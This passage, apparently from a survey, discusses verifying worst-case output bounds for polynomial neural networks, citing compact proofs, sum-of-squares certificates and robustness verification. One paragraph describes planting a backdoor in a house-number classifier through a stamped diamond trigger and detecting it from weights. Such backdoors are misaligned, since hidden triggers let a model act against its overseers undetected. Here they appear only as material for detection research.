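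The amount of computation depends on the number of complex solutions, which rises sharply from degree two to degree four. For generic weights, one layer of h squaring units on d inputs gives 2·min(d, h) solutions. Two squaring layers, each at least as wide as the input, give 2(3^d − 1). With 20 inputs and at least 20 units in each layer, that is 40 solutions for one layer and about 7 billion for two.

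Narrow layers reduce the number of solutions. With four inputs and four units in the first layer, there are 160 solutions if the second layer also has four units, 128 if it has three and 64 if it has two. Another example by Alexandr and colleagues, with cubing units, three inputs and two units in the first layer, has 81 solutions. The formula gives 81 for two inputs and 657 for three, so the count depends on the number of input directions that the first layer uses, not the total number of inputs. The deep examples that Alexandr and colleagues list have at most five inputs and use generic weights, not trained ones.

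Alexandr and colleagues prove that if the input has a unique top class, the method can compare that class with each other class separately and take the smallest distance.

### Averages over inputs

Averages are far easier to compute than maxima. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, the average of f is

3(‖a₁‖⁴ + … + ‖aₙ‖⁴)/(d(d+2)),

which needs only the lengths of the rows. For deeper stacks of bilinear layers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute Gaussian averages of products of two networks' outputs by working through the layers one at a time. They never have to write out the full polynomial, whose coefficients would be too numerous.

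But an average can miss a spike in the output. Suppose d = 1,000 and we add one row of length 10. The largest output becomes at least 10,000, while the average rises by only 0.03. Fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ random inputs would make the new row contribute more than 1,000 to the output. We could detect this spike from the row's length, but a spike can also come from many rows that each point only weakly in a common direction, as in the matrices that Hopkins and Tiegel used against the older list of test vectors.

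Weight-based averages can still detect some hidden behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer to read house numbers from photographs, then added a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared checkpoints using several similarity scores, and measured how sharply each score separated checkpoints saved before the backdoor from those saved after. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, while their weight-based Gaussian average gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on stamped images gave 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger. The Gaussian average needs earlier checkpoints, and it detects a change in the network but does not bound how large any output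 can get.

Bounding a network's average behavior on real data does not require its weights. If the network stays below a limit on a million independent samples, then with 95% confidence it exceeds that limit on at most about three inputs per million from the same source. This does not protect against someone who chooses inputs deliberately.

### Weight-based analysis of trained models

Pearce and colleagues studied trained bilinear layers one at a time, where the output in a chosen direction is a quadratic form xᵀQx. For digit recognition, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues of Q were far from zero. Keeping only a handful for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Models of the same size trained from different starting points had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

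Language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers showed a similar pattern. The activations of learned output features were approximated using only the top eigenvectors of the layer before. On inputs where a feature was active, the approximation from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

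The paper mentions bounds on a layer's outputs only as something that might plausibly follow from this kind of analysis. One layer is easy to bound, since its largest output on the unit sphere is the largest eigenvalue of Q, and discarding all eigenvalues of size at most δ changes the output by at most δ. The second layer is harder to bound. If h is the first layer's output and e is the error from discarding small eigenvalues, a quadratic form S in the second layer changes by at most ‖S‖(2‖h‖‖e‖ + ‖e‖²), where ‖S‖ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. A 1% error in h can therefore cause an error of up to about 2% of ‖S‖‖h‖², which may be much larger than 2% of the actual output because h may never point along the top eigenvector of S.

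*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the approach to stacks of layers. It introduces an algorithm that diagonalizes such a network and truncates it to any precision, and it finds low-rank structure in a multilayer model trained on house numbers. Low rank is encouraging for certification, but a small truncation error does not bound the truncated network's largest output. The field is also young. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, counts only three substantive works on interpretability and ranks it as the second least developed stage it covers, after tokenization, the step that splits text into units.

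### Proofs about a small transformer

The clearest measurements of how worst-case errors build up come from models that aren't polynomial. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no other layers, to find the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They worked out how the models solved the task and used this to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. The table below shows results for four of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over the 151 models.

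| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's three paths and check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation of how the model works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one path by a low-rank matrix, bounding the error from singular values alone | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

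The explanation reduces computation by a factor of about 67 million, but the proved accuracy falls from 99.92% to 70.2%. In the last row, the bound is useless even though the model is as accurate as before.

Gross and colleagues trace the problem to small leftover terms that have no known structure. The matrix that determines where the model attends is a product of several weight matrices. It is almost exactly rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. If one approximates each weight matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the bound on accuracy becomes trivial.

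These proofs concern average accuracy, so they don't bound the largest output. They still assume the worst case for the parts that the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a strength, because the tightness of the bound then measures how good the explanation is. For someone who needs a bound, however, every unexplained component makes it looser.

### Output bounds on trained quartic networks

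Researchers have computed bounds for trained polynomial networks of degree four, but only over small boxes. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) tried to prove that an image keeps its predicted class when every pixel may change by up to ε. For each rival class, this means minimizing g, the correct class's score minus the rival's, over the box of allowed images.

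Their method adds a correction to g so that the sum is convex and ordinary gradient descent finds its true minimum. For pixels zᵢ that range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the correction is α times the sum of (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ). It is never positive inside the box, so the minimum of the corrected function is a valid lower bound for g. It also adds 2α to the curvature in every direction, which is enough to make the function convex if α is at least half the size of g's most negative curvature. When the bound is not conclusive, the algorithm cuts the box in half and computes a new bound on each part.

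The correction lowers g by at most αdε². For images with 784 pixels, this bound is 0.18α at ε = 0.015 and 71α at ε = 0.3, so the method works much better on small boxes. The table shows results for degree-four networks on images of digits (MNIST) and objects (CIFAR10 and STL10), with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column gives the share of images for which a search found no change of class. No valid method can prove that the class stays the same for a larger share.

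| Images | Accuracy | ε | Proved by interval arithmetic | Proved by DeepT-Fast | Proved by convex correction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 0.015 | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | 98.6% | 0.026 | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 62.6% | 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 62.6% | 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| STL10 | 38.1% | 1/255 | 0% | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

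Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each intermediate value, proved nothing about any image. DeepT-Fast, an existing method that also tracks how those values vary together, did better, but its results worsened quickly as ε grew. The convex correction settled almost every MNIST image at ε = 0.015. On CIFAR10, doubling ε from 1/255 to 2/255 increased the share of unsettled images from 1.2% to 14%. On STL10, where each image has 27,648 inputs, the average time was about 41 minutes per image.

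Each step in these networks multiplies the previous layer by a new linear function of the input, which raises the degree by one, so they reach degree four differently from two squaring layers. In an appendix, Abad Rocamora and colleagues extend their formulas to stacked blocks of degree two, the structure considered here.

The results show that tight bounds are often feasible for trained quartic networks near a given image, but they do not establish how large an output could become far from all images. No published study appears to have measured how loose certified bounds are over the whole sphere for a trained quartic network.

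### Trained weights and the data distribution

One response to the hardness results is to stop seeking bounds over all inputs. Real images and sentences occupy a tiny part of the input space, so a verifier that covers the whole sphere mostly checks inputs that will never occur. For errors that compound, Gross and colleagues similarly suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. But backdoors and deliberate attacks rely on untypical inputs, and guarding against those was a main reason to analyse the weights.

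The opposing view is that a trained network need not resemble the matrices in the hardness proofs. Those matrices encode logical formulas or graphs, and there is no known reason why training on images or text would produce them. At practical sizes, the reduction from 3-SAT can also encode only very small formulas, with about five variables for a first layer of 4,096 units. As the previous section showed, certificates also work well for many random matrices, which were not designed to be hard.

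This argument is weaker for comparisons between scores. The clique construction needs only one input per vertex, so a network with 4,096 inputs can encode a graph with 4,096 vertices, and finding the largest clique in such a graph can be very hard in practice. Someone could use this to deliberately build a network that is hard to verify exactly, although its scores would be nearly tied. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a network.

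On balance, the hardness results alone are a poor reason to give up on bounds for all inputs. They rule out an efficient method that is tight for every network, but a developer needs a bound for only one network at a time. The losses that Gross and colleagues measured are a better reason for pessimism, because they occurred in trained models with a known mechanism. But those losses came from bounding components separately and combining the errors, whereas an SoS certificate bounds the whole polynomial at once.

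An experiment could test how much worst-case hardness matters in practice. For a trained two-layer network that has 50 inputs, or depends on only 50 input directions, the degree-four certificate gives an upper bound on the largest output by solving a semidefinite program whose matrix has 1,275 rows, which current solvers can easily handle. Hill-climbing from many starting points would give a lower bound. If the two bounds differed by a factor of 2 on typical trained networks, worst-case hardness would matter little at that size. If they differed by a factor near √50, or about 7, the case for using the data distribution would be much stronger.
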